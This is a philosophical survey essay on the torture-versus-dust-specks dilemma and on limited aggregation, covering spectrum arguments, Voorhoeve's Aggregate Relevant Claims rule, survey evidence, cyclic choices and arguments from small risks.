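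The burning version is better than Yudkowsky's own because it spells out the middle of the sequence. It also makes clear that the argument requires only judgements about which of two outcomes is worse, not units of suffering.

### Why multiply?

Paul Gowder, another blogger, objected that Yudkowsky was relying on his own intuitions without defending them. Yudkowsky replied later that month in *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*. He agreed that moral argument can start only from intuitions, but thought some deserve much less trust than others.

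His main example is how people judge large numbers. They show scope insensitivity, meaning their concern hardly grows with the size of a problem. They would pay only 28 per cent more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than to protect one, and the same amount to save 5,000 lives as 50,000. In an Israeli experiment, people gave far more to treat one sick child than to treat a group of eight that included the child, although the total cost of treatment was the same.

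This is a good reason to distrust the endpoint judgement. If people can't feel the difference between one child and eight, they would probably find it obvious that no number of specks is as bad as torture, whether or not it was true. The step premise is less vulnerable, because scope insensitivity makes people give too little weight to the extra victims, which if anything should make each step look better than it is. But the research can't show that the endpoint judgement is false, because someone who thinks that numbers don't matter in this case isn't misjudging how large the number is.

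Yudkowsky next argues that the value of saving a life doesn't depend on how many other people exist on the far side of the universe, or on how well they are doing, so saving three lives is worth three times as much as saving one. He applies the same rule to harms, so that two independent occurrences of a harm are exactly twice as bad as one. This rule conflicts with any view on which each extra headache counts for less than the one before, because the badness of a headache then depends on how many strangers have one. Lexical priority is compatible with the rule, since a person who ranks outcomes first by the amount of torture, and looks at specks only to break ties, can count every speck equally.

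Yudkowsky argues against lexical priority on the grounds that the lower value would never affect a decision. He illustrates this with Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, whose First Law forbids them to harm a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. He credits the computer scientist Peter Norvig with the point that if this law had strict priority over the other two, the robots would never show any sign of having the others, because some tiny consideration of human safety would always determine what they did. People who say that no amount of money is worth a life will still drive an extra mile to save ten dollars, though driving carries a small risk of death.

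The robots illustrate well how demanding lexical priority is. They don't show that it is wrong, because people might fail to live up to it. But someone with a lexical view like Dorsey's needs a principled way to ignore very small risks, or else has to condemn nearly everything people do for convenience.

### Thresholds, biscuits and steaks

The most common objection in the comments was that a speck is too small to count. One reader asks us to imagine iron bars that spring back undamaged from any force below 100 newtons. Applying 90 newtons to each of five billion bars is clearly better than applying 110 newtons to one. Another compares stealing one cent each from five million people with stealing $49,999 from one person. The first theft takes a dollar more in total, but only the second is likely to ruin somebody.

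These examples show why we can't just add up forces or sums of money. However, the bars below the threshold suffer no damage, while the people with specks do, by stipulation, suffer an irritation. If the irritation counted for nothing, there would be no reason to spare 3^^^3 people from it, even if we could do so without giving anything up. And if a speck is nothing, the argument can use a stubbed toe instead. The money example has the same problem, because Yudkowsky is adding harms rather than sums of money. He can agree that losing $49,999 is much more than 4,999,900 times as bad as losing a cent, as long as some larger number of one-cent losses would be at least as bad.

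Others said that torture and irritation differ in kind. One commenter compared the question to asking how many biscuits equal one steak, then accusing anyone who answers "no number" of scope insensitivity. This is a fair complaint about Yudkowsky's tone, but the version of the step-by-step argument that uses burns makes the difference in kind hard to defend. Every victim before the final comparison suffers the same kind of pain, a burn, and only the amount changes. If torture differs in kind from the touch of a needle, the difference has to appear somewhere between two burns that nobody could tell apart.

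It is more defensible to distrust all intuitions about such numbers. One of the first commenters wrote that the human moral machinery wasn't designed for questions with 3^^^3 in them, so he didn't trust any answer that he found obvious. This is a reason to suspend judgement, or to rely on versions with smaller numbers, like Norcross's. It doesn't support choosing the specks, because the endpoint judgement is also about such numbers.

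The view that survives the step-by-step argument accepts a break and says where it could be. A reader of *Circular Altruism* held such a view. For any two intensities of suffering, he said, there is some finite amount of the worse one that he would avoid even if that meant a nearly infinite amount of the milder one. He need only say that enough tortures are worse than any number of slightly milder ones, not that a single torture is, as in the result by Arrhenius and Rabinowicz. He admitted that he was accepting a counterintuitive implication, but his view is still more careful than most of the replies on either side.

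*[SEQ RERUN] Torture vs. Dust Specks* (2011), a LessWrong repost for discussion, drew an argument that doesn't use steps of this kind. Suppose that a speck adds one unit of pain, and that torture raises a person from zero to a trillion. Alice and Bob start with no pain, Charlie with one unit, Diane with two, and so on up to Zack, who has 999,999,999,999. If everyone except Alice gets a speck, there will be exactly one person at every level from zero to a trillion. The same is true if someone tortures Alice instead. The outcomes differ only in who suffers what, so it seems they must be equally bad. With another trillion people like this, the specks would be as bad as two tortures.

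Another reader accepted the argument for this case, but not for one in which everybody starts at zero. That seems reasonable, since Zack's speck pushes him to the level of torture, and no one's speck would do that if everybody started at zero. One can also reject the argument altogether by caring about how much each person loses, and not only about how much pain people end up with. Alice stands to lose a trillion units, and everyone else at most one.

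### Surveys, robots and days at the beach

Most LessWrong readers who took a side disagreed with Yudkowsky. In the site's 2012 survey, 435 people chose the specks and 261 the torture, while 225 were unsure and 240 didn't answer. Of this group, 62 per cent called themselves consequentialists. *LessWrong survey results*, an analysis of the same data, found that consequentialists were significantly more likely than others to choose torture. Another reader calculated that 41 per cent of consequentialists still chose the specks, compared with 65 per cent of virtue ethicists and 67 per cent of a small group of deontologists.

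Respondents selected themselves, and many had read Yudkowsky's arguments, so the survey doesn't show what most people think. But it is evidence against the idea that his readers simply adopted his conclusion. It is also a reminder that consequentialists need not accept full aggregation, since they can rank outcomes by something other than total suffering.

*A response to “Torture vs. Dustspeck”* takes its subtitle from Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. It argues that more than suffering is at stake, because a society that allowed the torture would violate individual self-determination, a principle that LessWrong's members had discussed building into a "friendly" artificial general intelligence. A commenter answered that this adds a consequence the dilemma excludes. If nobody ever found out about the torture, society would stay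 the same and the question would remain.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, defends a similar conclusion in *Defending One-Dimensional Ethics*, though he does not mention the specks. He stages a dialogue between utilitarian and non-utilitarian versions of himself. The utilitarian argues, from the small risks that people willingly take, that giving 100 million people a nice day at the beach can outweigh one person's senseless death. The question matters to Karnofsky because it affects how to do good. If modest benefits to enough people can outweigh everything else, it may be best to focus on animals, because there are so many of them, or on people not yet born, for instance by reducing the risk of human extinction. He says he is conflicted about this.

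### The argument in 2026

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the movements around Yudkowsky, cites the case as an example of "moral arithmetic" and says that most philosophers would vehemently object to its conclusion. In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) calls this extremely misleading because Torres leaves out Yudkowsky's arguments. Bentham's Bulldog adds that philosophers with no utilitarian sympathies, such as Michael Huemer, also accept the conclusion.

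The complaint is fair, but Yudkowsky invited the caricature. In the comments on his own post, he stated the conclusion of the spectrum argument without the steps, writing that if the thing multiplied by 3^^^3 is bad, it loses, "Period. End of discussion."

Bentham's Bulldog begins with a familiar sequence, from one person boiled in water at 200 degrees to a vast number of people in mildly uncomfortable water, then adds a new argument against a break at some level of intensity, where no number of pains below the break could outweigh one above it. The argument starts with a ten-minute pain just above the break. Shortening it by a second and giving it to 100,000 times as many people surely makes things worse. This step is repeated until each pain lasts one second. Each of these pains is then replaced with a ten-minute pain just below the break, which is surely worse again, since the drop in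 intensity is imperceptible and the pain lasts 600 times as long. By transitivity, enough of the milder ten-minute pains are worse than the original one, so there is no break.

Someone who defends a break between torture and discomfort can resist the argument in two ways. They can say that a single second of pain just above the break is worse than any number of ten-minute pains just below it. Or they can say that at some point, a pain that is one second shorter is less bad however many more people suffer it. The argument doesn't refute someone who accepts either claim, but it makes the break much less attractive.

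Bentham's Bulldog also argues that we should trust principles over judgements about cases. If our intuitions are right 90 per cent of the time, a true principle that applies to 100 cases will seem wrong in about ten of them, so one apparent counterexample shouldn't worry us much. This argument is less convincing here because the endpoint judgement is also a general claim, about every possible number of specks. It isn't clear why that judgement should count as a case and the step premise as a principle.

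A reader called Elif replied that the nervous system itself has discontinuities. A speck stimulates fibres that carry light touch, while torture stimulates fibres that carry pain. She proposed about five levels of suffering, each with lexical priority over the one below. But a pinprick also stimulates pain fibres, so her physiological distinction separates touch from pain, but not mild pain from torture. Nor does a difference in nerve fibres show that one harm above a line is worse than any number of harms below it.

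Others replied on the blog itself, and Bentham's Bulldog answered them two days later in *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks*. Avi Parrack offered a sequence of small steps that goes wrong. If someone warms a thimble of water very slightly while adding 100,000 times as many molecules, there seems to be more water in it. After enough repetitions, the thimble is empty because the water has boiled away. The example is a good warning against trusting small steps in general, but physics explains which step fails in the thimble and why. Bentham's Bulldog answers that badness has no comparable process that a small change could set off.

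A reader called Raph suggested that such a change might come at the point where pain becomes unbearable. Bentham's Bulldog replies that whether someone can bear a pain may depend on something as trivial as the colour of the light in the room. It would be strange if changing the light bulb could matter more than torturing a googolplex of extra people almost as badly.

Ibrahim Dagher prefers the view that each extra pain of a given intensity adds less to the total, which never passes a certain limit. Bentham's Bulldog objects, much as Yudkowsky did in 2008, that headaches in distant galaxies can't make my headache less bad. If the same limit applies to torture, torturing one more person would hardly matter when there are enough victims elsewhere. Another objection is that Dagher's view doesn't capture the intuition it was meant to save. People who choose the specks over the torture presumably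 think that no number of harms as bad as the *first* speck could outweigh the torture. On Dagher's view, enough such harms would outweigh it, and the specks don't only because the later ones count for less. Dagher answers that the later specks can be just as bad as the first if the scale of value isn't linear, and concedes that this makes his view look much more like the claim that torture is infinitely bad. He still gives the additive view a probability of about 40 per cent.

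## Limited aggregation: adding up only harms that are serious enough

Norcross, Temkin and Yudkowsky mostly ask which of two outcomes is worse. Defenders of limited aggregation usually ask whom we should help, and they start from two judgements. The first is that we should save a large enough number of people from paralysis rather than save one person from death. The second is that we should save one person from death rather than cure any number of mild headaches. Full aggregation conflicts with the second judgement, and a rule of always helping whoever stands to lose most conflicts with the first.

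The philosopher John Taurek rejected adding up different people's harms altogether in 1977. He thought that many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone's migraine, and that the deaths of five strangers are no worse an outcome than the death of one. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that the claim is only that fifty headaches might together be as bad as a migraine, not that they are the same thing. One person could sensibly decide that fifty headaches would be worse for her than a migraine, and the comparison still makes sense if the headaches are spread across fifty people. This is a good answer to the charge that sums of suffering are meaningless, but it doesn't show that such sums should always decide whom to help.

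T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), imagines a worker in a television studio who has fallen onto electric cables and is in agony. Turning off the power to rescue the worker would make billions of people miss the climax of the World Cup final. Scanlon thinks we should do it however many people are watching, because numbers matter only when the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. Frances Kamm had defended a similar principle in 1993. If we can either save one person's life, or save another person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat, she thinks the sore throat should not break the tie.

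### Voorhoeve's rule

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned this idea into a rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims. A claim here is a person's call on help. The rule works as follows:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim. It is stronger the more the help would improve that person's well-being, and the worse off the person would be without it.
2. Claims compete if we cannot satisfy them all.
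3. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
4. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

Suppose a claim to be saved from death has a strength of 100, a claim to be saved from paralysis 40, and a claim to be cured of a headache 0.01. Suppose also that a claim is relevant if it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest competing claim. Three cases of paralysis then outweigh one death, by 120 to 100. A billion headaches would add up to ten million, but each falls far short of the 25 needed to count against a death, so we should save the life. Headaches do count when they compete only with other headaches.

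Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, justifies drawing the line there by asking whether the person with the weaker claim could permissibly put it first. Someone about to become paralysed may use her own resources to save herself rather than a dying stranger, but someone with a headache may not cure it and let the stranger die. So even from the point of view of each person with a headache, saving the stranger takes priority when we compare the two claims one to one.

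Schönherr objects that this permission belongs to the person whose body is at stake. Someone choosing between strangers has no arm of her own to lose, so it is unclear why limits on self-concern should determine which claims she counts. Parfit had made much the same objection to Taurek, who argued that if the owner of an arm may save it rather than a stranger's life, then we may too. Voorhoeve uses the permission more modestly. His rule still puts one life before one arm, and it uses self-concern only to decide which claims may be added together. But the argument still has a gap, because a person can agree that her headache alone should give way to a life without agreeing that a billion people's headaches should.

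Voorhoeve replies in part that principles and judgements about cases support each other. The rule explains the two judgements, and their plausibility counts in favour of the rule, so it is worth knowing how many people share those judgements.

### What the public thinks

Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. Of these, 63.9 per cent held that preventing some number of cases of paraplegia should take priority over saving a life, but that preventing headaches should not, whatever their number. Another 31.2 per cent put the life first in both comparisons, and only 4.1 per cent gave the answers full aggregation requires. He notes that the sample is not representative even of philosophers.

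Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) put similar questions to a sample chosen to resemble the population of the United Kingdom, and analysed 389 responses. Participants advised the director of a health system who could fund only one of two programmes. One programme would cure a fatal disorder. The other would cure an uncomfortable nail disease in one choice and paraplegia in the second. At first each programme would cure 100 people. Participants who chose to save the lives then said how many people the other programme would have to cure to deserve equal priority, or that no number would be enough.

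For 71 per cent of participants, no number of people with the nail disease was enough, but only 13 per cent took that view of paraplegia. Depending on how the researchers classified ties, between 25 and 33 per cent of participants gave answers that fit limited aggregation, and between 10 and 12 per cent gave answers that fit full aggregation. Another 12 per cent always put lives first. Even under the classification that accounted for the most answers, 44 per cent of participants fitted none of these views, mainly because many gave equal priority to curing 100 people of either condition.

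So limited aggregation was the most popular of the three views, but most people did not hold it. The low support for full aggregation is more striking, though scope insensitivity might explain some of the "no number" answers. In a real case from 1990, the public was outraged when Oregon officials recommended that Medicaid, the public health insurance for poor people, put capping teeth ahead of treating otherwise fatal appendicitis because it was more cost-effective.

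### Choices that go in a circle

The spectrum argument can be applied to this rule. It starts with one death, a claim of strength 100, and each step makes the claims 10 per cent weaker and the group ten times as large. After 88 steps, the claims are as weak as a claim against a headache. Claims one step apart are always relevant to each other, and their total strength grows ninefold at each step, so the rule favours the larger group every time. But it doesn't favour the headaches over the death, because claims become too weak to count against a death at the fourteenth step, when their strength falls from 25.4 to 22.9.

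So the rule's rankings of pairs go in a circle. A shorter example uses one death (total strength 100), five cases of paralysis (200) and a hundred lost hands (1,200), with each claim against losing a hand having a strength of 12. Under the rule, we should prevent the paralysis rather than the death, the lost hands rather than the paralysis, and the death rather than the lost hands.

Li (2006), in *Can Many Headaches Morally Outweigh a Human Life?*, argues that the steps themselves are at fault. Each step treats a slightly lesser harm as equally bad and then compares only the numbers of people, and a series of such approximations can lead to a badly wrong conclusion. Approximations in general carry this risk, but the steps don't need any if claims have strengths like the ones above, because ten times as many people more than make up for a 10 per cent weaker claim. Li therefore has to deny,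 and does deny, that harms and numbers fit on a single scale.

The more common reply is that the rule concerns what we ought to do, not which outcome is better. Kelleher (2014), in *Relevance and Non-Consequentialist Aggregation*, grants for the sake of argument that full aggregation is right about outcomes. On this view, one can accept that enough headaches are worse than a death and still deny that we should cure the headaches and let the person die. Transitivity is much less compelling for "ought to be chosen over" than for "better than". Kelleher compares such choices to betting on Scrabble players when Anne always beats Bill, Bill always beats Clara, and Clara always beats Anne. If all three are in the final, you may bet on Anne. If Bill is then disqualified, you should bet on Clara.

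This reply works against the spectrum argument as Norcross and Temkin state it, but anyone who uses it must give up the endpoint judgement in its original form, as a judgement about which outcome is worse. Consequentialists also cannot use this reply.

It also has a drawback when all three options are open. Because we could prevent a death instead, the lost hands no longer count, and the rule requires us to prevent the paralysis. If the dying person were beyond help, the rule would require us to save the hands. We therefore have to find out whether we can save someone whom we will let die either way.

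Voorhoeve answers with an example about a spare room. You may decline to take in an asylum seeker, because sharing your home would be a real burden. Then an old friend, to whom you owe a long stay, asks to come. Now you may not keep the room empty, but you may give it to the asylum seeker instead of your friend. The friend's request changes what you may do even though you don't grant it. Similarly, he argues, saving hands would show disrespect to the dying person, while preventing paralysis would not.

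The example shows that this pattern of choice can make sense. But it makes sense largely because of the burden on you, and the rescuer bears no such burden. The hundred people who lose their hands could fairly complain that they lose them out of respect for someone who gains nothing from it.

### Adding people to both sides

In *On Limited Aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) finds the replies about third options convincing but raises a problem for cases with only two options. In most examples, everyone in a group faces the same harm. When people in the same group face different harms, "the strongest competing claim" could mean the strongest claim on the other side or the strongest claim on either side. Tomlin assumes that severe impairment is relevant to death and mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment, but mild impairment is not relevant to death.

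Suppose ten people facing severe impairment only just outweigh one dying person. Now suppose one person facing mild impairment joins the dying person's side, and a billion such people join the other. On the first reading, the one added claim counts because it competes with severe impairment, but the billion don't count because they compete with a death. Together, the death and the one mild impairment can therefore outweigh the ten severe impairments, and we should abandon the ten and the billion.

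The second reading avoids this problem but fails in another case. A lifeboat crew is on its way to save a hundred people from mild impairment rather than ten from severe impairment. The crew then learns that a dying person is with the hundred. On this reading, the mild impairments no longer count, because they are too minor compared with a death, and the ten severe impairments outweigh the one death. So the crew must turn around because it has learned that it could also save a life where it was heading. Respect for the dying person can hardly explain this, since turning around means letting that person die.

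Victor Tadros and others have responded by judging relevance locally, between particular claims, rather than against the strongest claim. A mild impairment can then count against a severe one even when somebody's life is also at stake, though it can't count against the death. This gives the right answer in both cases. The hundred still outweigh the ten, so the boat keeps going, and the billion outweigh the one person added to the other side. Van Gils develops a version that matches claims in sequence, which raises the questions of how to pair them and what to do with any part of a claim left over.

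Local relevance doesn't remove every problem with combining groups. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, uses verdicts from a 2018 paper by Joe Horton to construct three choices:

| Choice | The rule saves | The rule gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |

Each verdict is the kind limited aggregation should give. But over the three days, someone who follows the rule gives up exactly twice as many lives, arms and fingers as they save. In a single choice between the two totals, any sensible view would favor saving the larger one.

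Horton argued that limited aggregation faces a fatal dilemma over cases in which groups grow or combine. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (Hart, 2024) denies that it is fatal. The three-day example looks like the earlier circle, since arms outweigh lives, fingers outweigh arms, and a life outweighs fingers. Someone who has accepted the circle should probably have expected this result, but it is much harder to dismiss when people lose twice as much of everything. Limited aggregation still has defenders. Mann's *The relevance view* defends it against Tomlin, and Mann (2026) summarises a doctoral thesis that develops the view further.

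### Many small risks

Most people would drive to a pharmacy for a painkiller, although there is a tiny chance that the drive will kill them. Norcross built an argument on this in 1998, separate from his argument about speed limits. It has two premises:

1. It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
2. It is better that five million people each run this risk than that each has a moderate headache for 24 hours.

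By transitivity, one death is better than five million headaches. The first premise is plausible because the risks lead to five deaths on average. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one death is 99.3 per cent. The second premise applies the judgement about one drive to five million separate drives.

Norcross's conclusion is about outcomes, so someone who limits aggregation only in deciding whom to help can accept it. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, instead argues about what we may do. In one example, a poisoned patient has a headache and will die without an antidote. One antidote is certain to save her but leaves the headache. Another also cures the headache but has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing. It seems permissible to give her the second antidote and, if so, to give it to each later patient too. With enough patients, it is almost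 certain that about one in a billion will die and the rest will lose their headaches. If we may make this result almost certain, surely we may bring it about. Dougherty concludes that we can't both permit such small risks and forbid trading lives for headaches, but leaves open which to reject.

Michael Huemer's version, which Bentham's Bulldog restates, spreads the risks across space. Preventing everyone on Earth from stubbing a toe seems better than a one-in-*N* chance of preventing one torture, if *N* is large enough. Suppose the same choice arises in each of *N* distant galaxies, and what happens in one doesn't affect the others. If preventing the stubbed toes is better in each galaxy, it should be better in all of them together. But then preventing a vast number of stubbed toes is better than preventing an average of one torture. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must say either that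 even the tiniest chance of torture matters more than the toes, as on the strict lexical view that Yudkowsky attacked, or that which choice is better here depends on unconnected choices galaxies away.

In these two versions, the risks are independent, so there is always some chance that nobody dies or is tortured. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, gives a version that removes this chance. In Wu's slightly altered version, you walk down a corridor past a huge number of buttons. Each one cures a stranger's headache and gives someone else a ticket in a lottery with as many tickets as there are buttons. At the end, the holder of the winning ticket, if there is one, dies. Pressing any one button seems fine, and even required, since we would run such a tiny risk to bring somebody an aspirin. But pressing them all cures a huge number of headaches and is certain to kill one person,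 which limited aggregation forbids.

Wu replies that a series of permissible choices can be impermissible as a whole. You needn't give up a tiny fraction of a cent so that one stranger gains a dollar. But you should give up a whole dollar if that would bring a dollar each to an enormous number of strangers. So you may refuse any one of the tiny sacrifices, but not all of them. This is a good reason to doubt that a series of permissible choices is always permissible as a whole. However, the example depends on what people may keep for themselves, and the person in the corridor gives up nothing. Wu's reply also doesn't specify when that person should stop pressing.

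### Prospects or outcomes

A defender of limited aggregation can give a fuller answer by specifying how to measure claims under risk. One option is to judge each person's prospects beforehand and discount a claim by the chance that the harm will happen. With the invented numbers above, a one-in-a-million risk of death gives a claim with a strength of 0.0001, much weaker than a claim against a headache. This supports Norcross's second premise but not his first. Next to one person's certain death, the five million small claims are too weak to count, so on this view we should save that person even though about five others will die.

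This approach also allows us to press every button in the corridor, but only as long as nobody knows who will die. So the judgement that no number of headaches outweighs a death holds only when we know whose death it is. Norcross designed his example of the governor who bombs New York to discredit this sort of distinction.

The other option is to judge the outcomes afterwards. Pressing every button will kill somebody, and that person, whoever it is, has a full-strength claim, so the headaches don't count. This approach supports Norcross's first premise and rejects the second. It can still allow a single drive to the pharmacy if we discount a death that will probably never happen.

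The problem with this view is clearest in Dougherty's case. Each patient, including the one who will turn out to be unlucky, would reasonably choose the antidote that also cures the headache. On this view, a doctor with one such patient may give it to her, but a health service with enough patients must not give it to all of them, even though each runs the same risk as the doctor's patient and would make the same choice.
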